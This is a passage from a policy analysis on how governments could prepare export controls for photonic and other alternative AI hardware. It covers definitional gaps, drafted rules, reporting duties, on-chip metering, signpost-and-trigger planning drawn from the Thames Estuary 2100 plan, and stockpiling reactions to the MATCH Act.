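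The lower threshold fits photonic chips even less well. It is based on the score divided by chip area, but only the area of logic chips with non-planar transistors counts, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make. A photonic chip from an old factory may have no area that counts, which would make the divisor zero and the result undefined.

The gap does not affect the best current prototypes. Lightmatter's processor would have needed to be about nine times as fast to reach the 2022 analog threshold. The United States also controls some components through a separate entry in the 2023 text, which covers certain fast, efficient modulators that imprint analog signals on light. But a much faster successor could fall into the gap, and officials would then have to decide what "digital processing unit" means while companies were already selling the product.

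A short separate entry for non-digital processors would close the gap without making the calculation harder for makers of ordinary chips. It could reuse the 8-bit convention of 2022. Adding the entry would, strictly speaking, be acting now, but it would burden almost nobody while no product reaches the threshold. It would also remove most of the lead time for exports under US jurisdiction.

Such an entry would not reach chips that Chinese companies make with their own equipment. A performance score may also be a poor guide to what unfamiliar hardware can do. The Tsinghua chip described earlier was reportedly very fast at certain computer-vision tasks, but that does not make it useful for training a language model. An entry based on speed alone could restrict harmless sensors and cameras.

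### Drafted rules and the power to issue them

If officials prefer not to put a definition in force, they can draft the rule and keep it ready. The public procedure takes little time once they decide to act. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security can change controls without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Its rule for chip factories took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply with the new requirements from 31 January. A draft therefore saves the time needed to write the rule and agree on it within the government.

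Preparation may also prevent mistakes. The October 2022 rule accidentally imposed a national-security control on some computer technology, which created new licence requirements for every country except Canada. The bureau corrected this a year later, and it corrected the licence table in the January 2025 rule within four weeks. After the 2022 rule came out, one commenter found that the bureau did not seem ready to advise the public on it.

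In its 2023 reply to the comments, the bureau agreed that consulting industry beforehand can reduce unintended consequences, but argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to obtain key machines and stockpile components. A draft written years ahead could reduce this conflict between consultation and speed, because technical advisers could review it before the rule was urgent. Writing the draft would take a few officials some months, and it would need regular updates.

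Drafts held in reserve are rarely public, so it is hard to judge how well they have worked. The closest public example is a rule the bureau proposed under the Biden administration to make developers of the most advanced AI models report safety tests and security measures. *Radical Optionality* recounts that the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. A draft can therefore become useless for political reasons even if the technology has not changed.

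A regulator also needs the legal power to issue the rule. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a control that required a new statute might come far too late. The bureau can already add items and destinations to its lists, and in November 2026 it extended licence requirements to five more countries this way. It can also write future changes into a rule. For example, a factory can use a chip's estimated transistor count to show that it is not a controlled AI chip. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the January 2025 rule scheduled the limit to rise from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

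*Radical Optionality* cites California's SB 1047 as an example of what happens without such flexibility. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. If the governor had not vetoed it, the threshold would have been out of date within months. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. But delegation weakens democratic control, because unelected officials decide which companies carry the burden.

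### Reporting duties

Reporting requirements let officials learn what companies are making and selling without stopping them. For the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that new reports and requests would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. At $200 an hour, that comes to $77,000, far less than the $5 million that a month saved might be worth. The cost is probably higher, because companies must gather technical data before they fill in a form and may worry about exposing trade secrets. The bureau also expected 375 more licence applications a year.

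Requiring advance notice is a stronger form of monitoring. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a procedure that required exporters of certain less powerful AI chips to notify it before the first shipment to China under a purchase order. Officials then had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse it. A similar procedure for non-digital processors would let officials see who was buying them, and would probably cost industry less than full licensing.

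Makers of photonic and analog processors could report their chips' speed, precision, memory, manufacturing process and largest customers. They could also report whether anyone had trained a model on the chips, since training ability was the unknown most worth resolving in the earlier calculation. Chinese makers, again, would not have to report, so a government needs people who can read technical papers, obtain chips and test them.

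### Laboratories, experts and allies

Governments find such people hard to hire because private companies can pay many times a government salary, and US hiring procedures are slow. Britain gives its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Bullock (2026). *Radical Optionality* suggests a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. That would be cheaper than permanent staff, though experts who work in the industry could have conflicts of interest.

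Such a laboratory would help hardware controls most by recognizing a technological surprise early. In the simulated futures of the previous section, a year's delay in noticing the surprise raised the number of futures in which preparing failed from 41 to 85 out of 100. If a laboratory cut that delay to three months, and harm grew by 1 unit a month, it would be worth up to 0.45 units, or $45 million on the assumptions above. A small team that bought photonic processors and tried to train models on them might cost less than that over ten years. But the team would help only if foreign companies sold their chips openly or published honest results.

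Talks with allies can save even more time, because the Dutch took almost two years to close much of the gap in the controls on immersion machines. Shortening such a delay by a year would be worth 0.6 units on the same assumptions. Countries have agreed early on controls for an immature technology before. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items that matched those of international partners. Quantum computers had few practical uses at the time, so exporters had relatively little business to lose.

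Allies could agree in advance on a shared definition of a photonic AI processor, or on what evidence would justify a control. Each government would still have to decide later whether to impose the control, and might want something in return. The talks need only a few officials and might save months, so they seem worthwhile.

### Verification hardware takes years to build

Some proposals would build controls into the hardware itself, for instance by having a chip record how much computing it has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring computing power, checking claims about its use and enforcing limits. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least mature, but some others are ready now. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who uses many chips, and software has recognised AI training with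 95% accuracy in tests where users did not try to hide it.

The main example is on-chip metering, a tamper-resistant count of a chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but these were built for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add about half a percent to the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. No such system is ready yet. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would then need another four years to become widespread.

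A government that started today would therefore have widespread metering between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that this may be too late, because governments can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily to end that concentration. If it succeeds before metering is widespread, governments would lose the power to require the mechanisms, even though they might work. The urgency depends on how long the concentration lasts, and Ansari cites estimates ranging from years to decades.

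For most instruments, a regulator can delay some of the work until the evidence improves, but metering would take five and a half to eight years. If the hardware spread within five years of a surprise, a government that waited for the surprise would have metering only after the spread. Even with an early start, 55% to 80% of the risk would have passed before metering was widespread, assuming a surprise is equally likely in each of the next ten years. If metering could then prevent all 20 units of harm that occur before a prepared control takes effect, it would prevent only 0.2 to 0.45 units in expectation, given a 5% chance of a surprise over the decade.

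A meter in a TSMC chip does nothing about a photonic processor from an old Chinese factory. Research on meters may be worthwhile for governing ordinary chips, but it is weaker preparation for a hardware surprise than a good definition or a testing laboratory. It would be cheaper to check whether today's monitoring methods still work on alternative hardware. The software that recognises training relies on signals such as power use and graphics processor activity, which might look quite different on a photonic machine.

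### The case for radical optionality

The fullest argument for preparation in AI policy is *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. It starts from four premises:

- AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
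- A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, testing of AI models, better security at AI companies, flexible definitions and more expert staff. In their view, these measures would burden companies only negligibly, and taxpayers would pay nearly all the cost. The proposal is "radical" in how much they would spend on it, which is "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would not matter, given what is at stake.

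The fourth premise matters most for hardware controls, and the evidence for it is mixed. It holds for expert staff and verification hardware, which take years to assemble, but less so for rules, since the bureau can put a new one into force within days of deciding to. A regulator should therefore give priority to the people and tests that help it decide.

The claim that the burdens are negligible is plausible for most of the measures on the list. According to Winter and Bullock, the abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and none of the AI companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea. But the claim is harder to defend for broad definitions. The comments on the October 2022 rules came from companies that had to classify huge numbers of products, and one commenter estimated that the rules affected tens of millions of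 items.

The running example gives less support to an almost unlimited budget. It also has a 95% chance that the money is wasted, but the regulator should pay at most 3.5 for preparation. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of the harm occurs before a prepared control takes effect. At a 5% chance of a surprise, the value of preparation rises with the full harm to a maximum of 7.5 when the harm is 200, then falls to zero at 950. Above 950, the regulator should act now instead of accepting even a short delay.

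Winter and Bullock would probably answer that early regulation could deprive society of much of AI's benefit. That changes the result. If broadening costs 40 and a surprise would do harm worth 1,000, preparation is worth up to 28. Their case for spending heavily on preparation therefore depends on both errors causing large losses. This may be true of rules for AI in general, but it is doubtful for a narrow control on photonic processors, which few companies sell.

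### Powers that get used, or fade away

Critics worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock raises the same concern and admits that nobody can rule out abuse. *Radical Optionality* argues that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of its proposed measures gather information rather than restrict anyone. It leaves out wider emergency powers, partly because of a dispute in which the US government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the AI company Anthropic.

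That reply applies better to laboratories and reports than to a drafted control and the power to issue it. Suppose preparing also creates some chance that, in a decade without a surprise, officials impose a needless control at a cost of 10. If the chance of a surprise is 5%, preparing is still better than waiting as long as the chance of a needless control is below about 26%. Congress could reduce that risk by making any new control expire unless officials justify it again.

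Unused capacity also decays. Experts leave for better-paid jobs, drafts refer to obsolete products, and new governments drop their predecessors' projects. To take a small example, the analog paragraph in the chip definition was in force for less than 13 months. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, each year of readiness is worth 0.35, so a preparation that costs 1 must stay usable for almost three years to recover its cost. It is better to compare instruments by their cost per year of readiness, including upkeep, than by their initial price.

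More basically, a prepared government might not act at all. Tewari cites a 2004 paper by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal to caution that a series of decisions is not automatically a real option. The decision-maker must have a credible right to take the later step, a limit on its losses and a meaningful choice about whether to take it. A drafted rule would have no value if officials would never broaden the controls, for example because they feared retaliation or wanted a trade deal.

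Suppose officials sometimes fail to use the prepared control in surprises where they should, and the full harm of 100 then occurs. Preparing is better than waiting only if they use the control in at least 29% of the surprises where they should. A combination of modest failings can also make preparing worse than waiting. If officials have a 50% chance of acting when they should and a 10% chance of acting when they should not, the average loss from preparing is 5.2, slightly more than from waiting.

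Tewari warns companies that a pilot without a rule for when to deploy and when to stop can become a "recurring cost center". A monitoring office can likewise publish reports for years without anyone having decided which result would lead to a control.

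## Signposts and triggers: deciding in advance when to act

Flood and water supply planners have a method for deciding when to act. They choose a first step, list the later steps they might need, and settle in advance what evidence will start each one. The indicators they watch are signposts, and the level of an indicator at which a planned step starts is a trigger.

### Plans with later steps built in

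Warren Walker and co-authors set out an early version of the method in 2001. A government adopts a basic plan, works out how it could fail, and prepares responses in advance. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes responses that protect the plan, correct it, or take advantage of good news. If the plan's basic assumptions no longer hold, the government starts again.

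Walker's version gives little guidance on the order of the steps, so Haasnoot and colleagues combine it with a map of possible sequences. Each action has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Analysts estimate these dates over many simulated futures and draw the actions like metro lines, with stations where a planner can change to another line. In one illustrative map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Of the four alternatives, two last for the rest of the century, one fails within about five years, and one lasts in all but one scenario. A planner might choose the last of these and watch for signs of the scenario in which it fails. A rough date, such as "within 40 to 60 years", is enough.

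Hardware controls have sell-by dates too. A control on foreign equipment, for example, lasts only until Chinese factories can replace that equipment.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of water management in the Rhine delta. The test shows that planners can use the method, but not that it beats others. They acknowledge that this is hard to show, citing an older argument that following one plan over time proves little without a competing plan for comparison.

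### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used such a plan since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from surges of seawater, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. Replacing it too late could be disastrous, but doing so too early could waste much of an investment that Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, put at up to £9 billion.

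Reeder and Ranger explain that the planners began with the defences instead of a forecast. They worked out the water levels at which the walls, the Barrier and an improved Barrier would each fail, then looked for measures that would work beyond each level. For testing, they first assumed that extreme water levels could rise by as much as 4.2 metres by 2100. Later research cut that figure to 2.7 metres, but the near-term recommendations stayed the same.

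The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) names ten indicators, including average sea level, the condition of the defences, how often the Barrier closes, and public attitudes to flooding. The limit on closures is an average of 50 a year, because more frequent use would leave too little time for maintenance. To decide when to start each major measure, the planners took the date it would be needed and subtracted the time to plan and build it, which could be 20 years or more. If an indicator changes faster than expected, the agency brings the dates forward.

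The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. River flows were also rising, but they vary so much that the agency couldn't tell a lasting change from chance.

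The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed after the first full review:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement or upgrade of the Barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Decision on which option to build | 2050 | 2040 |
| Higher walls upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Higher walls downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |

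The agency moved the Barrier decision ten years earlier but kept the same date for having the new defences in operation. It wanted more time for planning and approval, so it increased the lead time from 20 years to 30. Planning for the downstream walls should also start earlier, between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. A regulator should therefore review its estimate of the lead time as often as it reviews the danger.

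The Environment Agency also separates what it will do from when it will do it. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the deadlines may move but the required heights of the walls will not. Until the agency chooses an option, it plans to secure land for all of them. A drafted hardware rule is similar, since its content can stay fixed while its date depends on events.

The hardest test of the Thames plan, the Barrier decision, is still up to 14 years away. So far, the plan has shown that an agency can keep monitoring and revise its dates. In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). But the sea rises slowly and does not react to the plan, whereas a hardware surprise could develop within a few years, and the companies involved may hide it.

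### Counting back from the date a control must work

*Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, distinguishes a signal, a trigger and a threshold. The threshold is the point at which harm begins. The trigger starts the change of plan early enough to avoid that harm, and the signal warns that the trigger is approaching. For a hardware control, the trigger must come before the threshold by at least the lead time, and the evidence must exist even earlier because officials take time to notice it.

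The first Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment give an idea of the lead time when an ally has to follow American rules. The American rules came out in October 2022. The Dutch government announced its own measure on 8 March 2023, published it on 30 June and put it into force on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The whole process took almost 11 months, with five until the announcement, nearly four more until publication, and two for companies to adapt. Japan had also agreed to new restrictions, as Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) notes, and its rules took effect in July 2023, about nine months after the American ones.

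The next Dutch control took effect much sooner after it was announced. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced on 6 September 2024 that more types of machine would need a licence from the following day. The government could act quickly because it was extending an existing licensing system. But this was the control on immersion machines described earlier, which came 23 months after the American rules.

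Suppose a control on photonic processors must work by January 2032 and needs an American rule followed by an allied one. Officials take a year to notice the evidence, or three months if they have a testing laboratory. American officials then take six months to write and agree on a rule, or one month if they have a draft. The ally takes another 11 months, as the Dutch did in 2022–23, or two if it has already agreed on the text. All these durations except the Dutch one are assumptions.

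| Preparation | Lead time | Delay in noticing | Latest date to decide | Evidence must exist by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 12 months | August 2030 | August 2029 |
| Drafted rule | 12 months | 12 months | January 2031 | January 2030 |
| Drafted rule and text agreed with the ally | 3 months | 12 months | October 2031 | October 2030 |
| The same, with a testing laboratory | 3 months | 3 months | October 2031 | July 2031 |

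A rule drafted in advance saves five months, and the agreement and the laboratory save nine each. Together they reduce how early the regulator needs evidence, from at least 29 months before the harm begins to six.

Nobody knows the deadline. If experts put it anywhere between 2031 and 2034, a regulator more worried about being late than about acting needlessly should count back from 2031. It can also work forward from signposts that usually appear at least 29 months, or six months, before hardware spreads.

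### False alarms and missed alarms

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer real surprises but produces more false alarms, which lead to needless controls. The earlier break-even rule still applies, so acting is justified when the probability of a surprise, updated for the new evidence, exceeds the cost of acting divided by the cost of being late.

The threshold for an unprepared regulator is still 10%. A prepared regulator loses only another 30 if a surprise comes, so its threshold is about 33%. If slow allies meant that the harm done before its control took effect rose from 20 to 50, its threshold would fall to about 17%.

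These thresholds determine how strong the evidence must be. If the initial chance of a surprise is 5%, an unprepared regulator should act on evidence that is a little over twice as likely to appear if a surprise is coming as if one isn't. A prepared regulator should act only if the evidence is 9.5 times as likely. Preparation therefore lets the regulator ignore weak signs that would otherwise justify a control.

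Evidence often arrives in small pieces, none of them decisive. The British statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, originally for inspecting factory output. It is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each new observation *x*, the analyst updates a running total *S*:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − *k*)

The allowance *k* lies between the normal average and the average that would be worrying, so ordinary results tend to bring *S* back to zero, while a run of high results raises it. The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a chosen level *h*.

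Suppose that each quarter analysts count credible reports of a neural network trained on alternative hardware. Two reports are normal, four would be worrying, and *k* is 3.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With an alarm level of 5, the alarm triggers in the eighth quarter. A rule that required six reports in a single quarter would not have triggered by then. With an alarm level of 3, the alarm would have triggered half a year earlier.

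The lower level detects a real change sooner but gives more false alarms. If reports arrive independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), a level of 3 gives a false alarm about once every nine years and takes ten months on average to detect a real change. A level of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 47 years but takes 16 months on average to detect a change.

Whether the lower or higher trigger level is better depends on what the alarm starts. If harm grows by 1 unit a month, detecting a surprise six months sooner with the lower level saves 6 units, or 0.3 on average if the chance of a surprise is 5%. Over ten years, the chance of a false alarm is about two in three at the lower level and one in five at the higher one. If each alarm led straight to a control costing 10, the lower level would add about 4.4 to the average cost, far more than it saves. If the alarm only started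 laboratory tests costing 0.2, the lower level would add about 0.09 and be worthwhile, provided the earlier tests also brought the control forward. So the regulator should require stronger evidence before taking more expensive steps.

Officials can use CUSUM without estimating how likely a surprise is, which helps if they do not trust any such estimate, but they do need a stable baseline. A new state-funded laboratory could double the number of papers without bringing a frontier machine any closer, and a company that stopped publishing would lower the total just when it should rise.

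### Four signposts for alternative hardware

The table lists four proposed signposts, in order of how much warning they might give. No alternative device has yet gone through these stages, so the warning times are guesses to illustrate the method.

| Signpost | Possible trigger | Assumed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Published training run at scale | A run of 10²⁴ operations, mostly on the new device, that matches digital results | 36 months |
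| Volume production line | Capacity for 10,000 processors a year | 26 months |
| Major software support | Independent developers maintain tools for training on many devices at once | 18 months |
| Purchase by a frontier developer | An order too large for a trial | 8 months |

On these assumptions, the unprepared regulator in the earlier example needs 29 months to act, so the training run is the only signpost it can rely on. With a drafted rule, it could also use the production line. An agreed text would add software support, and a laboratory would add purchases. Later signposts are usually stronger evidence, so a shorter lead time lets the regulator decide on better information.

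**Training runs.** A loosely worded trigger would have produced a false alarm in 2024, when Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter model with optics but left most of the work to conventional electronics. The trigger should therefore specify how much of the arithmetic the new device must perform. The suggested minimum of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, but still large enough to rule out toy models. The trigger could also miss a real advance, because a laboratory that expects export controls has a good reason not to publish.

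**Production lines.** A factory that makes photonic parts may be making communication links instead of processors, and a new line may produce only test units for years. But an old factory could switch to photonic processors without building anything new or ordering unusual machines, and an analyst watching for construction would miss the switch.

**Software.** Support for standard tools is weak evidence by itself that others expect to use a device, because Lightmatter's processor already has it. Tools for large-scale training would be better evidence if people outside the company that makes the device maintained them. But a frontier developer could use the device without such tools appearing publicly, because it can write its own software and keep it private.

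A large purchase order shows that a developer is willing to risk money on the hardware, unless a government is paying or applying pressure. The developer may also plan to use the hardware only for inference. A company that designs and makes its own processors might never place an order that outsiders could see.

Combining signposts reduces the risk of being misled by one of them. Suppose a training run is five times as likely to appear when a surprise is coming as when one is not, and a production line is four times as likely. If the initial chance of a surprise is 5%, the run alone raises it to 21% and the line alone to 17%, both below the prepared regulator's threshold of one in three. Together they raise it to 51%. This assumes that the two signs are independent once we know whether a surprise is coming. If one company's publicity produced both, the second adds little evidence.

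A regulator could then take inexpensive steps, such as tests and talks with allies, at the first signpost and wait for a second before applying the control. Some surprises would show none of these signs in time, so the regulator also needs reviews at fixed dates, as on the Thames.

### Should a trigger bind officials?

Officials have reasons to delay a control even when the evidence for it is good. The control costs exporters money immediately, whereas the harm it prevents is uncertain and may fall on a later government. A binding trigger gives officials less opportunity to delay.

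Several leading AI companies already promise stricter safeguards when their models reach certain capabilities, but these promises mostly concern what each company will do by itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Those who ignored their own triggers could forfeit a bond. A government is unlikely to post a bond against its own inaction, but allies could share similar plans for hardware controls so that each knows what the others will do and when.

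Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was needed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Allies who cannot agree on how dangerous photonic processors are might therefore do better to agree on an observable trigger, such as a training run of a certain size. The experiments concerned climate policy, and nobody has tested the registry.

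The main argument against binding triggers is that they may be wrong. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Organisations also resist fixed triggers because committing to them means losing discretion and bargaining power. Without steady funding, the monitoring behind the triggers can shrink to occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

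The running example shows how accurate a binding trigger must be. If the trigger prevents a year of hesitation after a surprise, and harm grows by 1 unit a month, it saves 12 units. At a 5% chance of a surprise, the average saving is 0.6 units. A needless control costs 10 units, so the trigger is worth having only if it raises the chance of a needless control, in a decade without a surprise, by less than about six percentage points.

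Companies can also game a trigger. A photonics company could design its device to stay below a published level, as Nvidia did with the H20. A maker of digital chips might exaggerate a photonic rival's progress in the hope of getting the rival's products controlled. Publishing the trigger makes it harder for officials to ignore, but it also lets foreign buyers know when to stock up. The regulator could keep the exact level confidential but share it with a legislative committee, which could ask why the regulator hadn't acted once the level was reached.

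Under a less rigid version, meeting the trigger would give officials 60 days to impose the control or publish their reasons for not doing so. In a surprise, this two-month delay would add 2 units of harm, or 0.1 on average. The delay is justified if it lowers the chance of a needless control by about one percentage point.

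## How firms and rival states react to a control they expect

Companies and governments respond to controls, often before the controls exist. Buyers stock up, manufacturers move production to places the rule will not reach, and rival states spend more on substitutes. A regulator that prepares in public can therefore cause part of the harm it is preparing for. Most of the calculations so far assume instead that the chance of a hardware surprise does not depend on what the regulator does.

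### What reactions add to the cost of preparing

At a 5% chance of a surprise, the average loss is 2.5 from preparing and 5 from waiting. But visible preparation could cause an extra loss whether or not a surprise comes, for instance because foreign customers leave before anyone can cut them off. If that extra loss exceeds 2.5, preparing is worse than waiting. This threshold falls to 1.1 if the chance of a surprise is 3% and rises to 6 if it is 10%. At 20%, the best alternative to preparing is to act now, and preparing is worse than that once the extra loss exceeds 3.

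Early buying does harm only if a surprise comes, because a late control then prevents less of the harm from the surprise. If the chance of a surprise is 5%, the regulator could accept 50 units of harm from early buying, beyond the original 20, before waiting became better. Preparation might also give a rival a reason to fund alternative hardware, making a surprise more likely. Preparation stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of a surprise from 5% to more than about 13%.

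But small reactions add up. If preparing costs exporters 1 in lost business, adds 10 to the harm if a surprise occurs and raises the chance of a surprise to 7%, its average cost is 4.8, almost as much as waiting. Only reactions that the preparation causes should count. China planned for self-sufficiency in chips long before the current controls, and exporters already fear wider ones, so a regulator would not avoid these costs entirely by saying nothing about new controls.

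Buyers stock up before an expected control because it would take away their option to wait. Suppose a Chinese factory has a 60% chance of needing a certain machine next year. The machine costs 50 and is worth 100 if the factory needs it. Buying today gains 10 on average. Waiting gains 30, because the factory pays only if it needs the machine. If a control may close the market first, with probability *q*, waiting is worth only 30 × (1 − *q*), so the factory should buy at once when *q* is above two-thirds. If the machine is worth 150 to a factory that needs it, perhaps because of subsidies, the threshold falls to one-third. A government that badly wants its own chip industry will therefore stock up even when a control is less likely.

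### What Chinese firms bought before earlier controls

AEI's Fedasiuk and Torres recount that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed in January 2023 to restrict certain lithography machines. Buyers therefore had about 20 months to anticipate tighter rules before the Dutch extended their controls in September 2024. Chinese firms bought roughly 90 immersion machines in 2024.

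China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, compared with more than a third in 2024. If a fifth were China's normal share, roughly $5 billion of its nearly $12 billion of purchases in 2024 would have been above the normal level. That probably overstates the stockpiling, because since then the Dutch controls may have reduced sales to China and ASML's sales to other countries may have grown.

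Chinese firms also stocked up on chips, including the TSMC silicon that Huawei used in most of its 2025 AI accelerators. Fedasiuk and Torres expect that stock to run out as Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2026. Stockpiling chips only delays the effect of a control, while chipmaking machines can keep producing for as long as their owner can maintain them.

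Buyers have much less to hoard in photonic processors, because the best ones are still prototypes. Those who expect a control would more likely stockpile the equipment used to make them. Preparing controls openly should therefore do the least damage now, before there is a product worth buying in bulk.

### The MATCH Act and its 150 days

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) gives the supporters' case that American toolmakers face restrictions their allied competitors do not, and that this gap has let China import hundreds of Dutch immersion machines.

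The text that members introduced on 2 April 2026 sets this timetable:

| Days after enactment | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start talks with allied countries that make the equipment |
| 60 | List the equipment and the foreign factories to control |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks |
| 150 | Certify that all these allies have matching controls, or extend US controls to equipment from those that do not |
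| 240 | Meet the same deadline, if they have used the single 90-day waiver |

The United States could control a Dutch machine by claiming jurisdiction over the machine itself or by restricting the use of American components in it. It would also require licences to service machines in the listed factories, and would normally refuse them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* adds that the bill would prohibit exports of deep-ultraviolet machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted.

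The waiver clause requires officials to certify that a delay serves national security despite the risk that China will use it to stockpile equipment, and to report what they have done to prevent this. But the stockpiling could start long before anyone needs a waiver. At the 2024 pace, Chinese firms would buy about 37 immersion machines, worth $2–3 billion, in 150 days and about 59 in 240 days. Existing Dutch licensing should keep the actual numbers lower.

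The deadline is also short for allies. Even with the waiver, the bill gives them eight months, which is less time than Japan or the Netherlands needed to follow the American rules of October 2022. Both countries now have licensing systems they can extend, so they could move faster if they wanted to.

The Dutch government opposes the US chip export control bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far". Sjoerdsma objects to American law governing Dutch exports and would ask Washington not to enforce it. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers four days later, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner,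 Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML argues that a forced cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking. The company has sales to protect, but the evidence from the 2007 controls gives its argument some support.

In early December, Congress had not yet decided whether to pass the MATCH Act. Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April as a companion to the House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and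 Senate* (2026). Negotiators have since discussed adding the MATCH Act to the defence bill.

IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that export-control legislation by several senators, including a sponsor of the Senate version, is already "baked into" the defence bill. Banks did not name the MATCH Act. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. If the proposal became law on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, almost 14 months after Chinese buyers could first read the text.

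ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the act would write into law controls that an administration can now change at will, and calls them "almost immutable". Losing that flexibility is a drawback for a regulator who expects to learn more. But "almost immutable" is too strong for the April text, which expires after five years and lets officials lift the extra controls on an ally that adopts its own.

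### Rules that take effect at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security left buyers almost no time to react to its November 2026 rule on remote access, which took effect on the day of publication. The bureau did not open public comment until that day, and the comment period lasts 60 days. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on basic matters such as the computing threshold and how to add up linked data centres, but exporters must follow the rule while the bureau considers their comments. The main relief for shipments already on their way is a conditional 30-day grace period.

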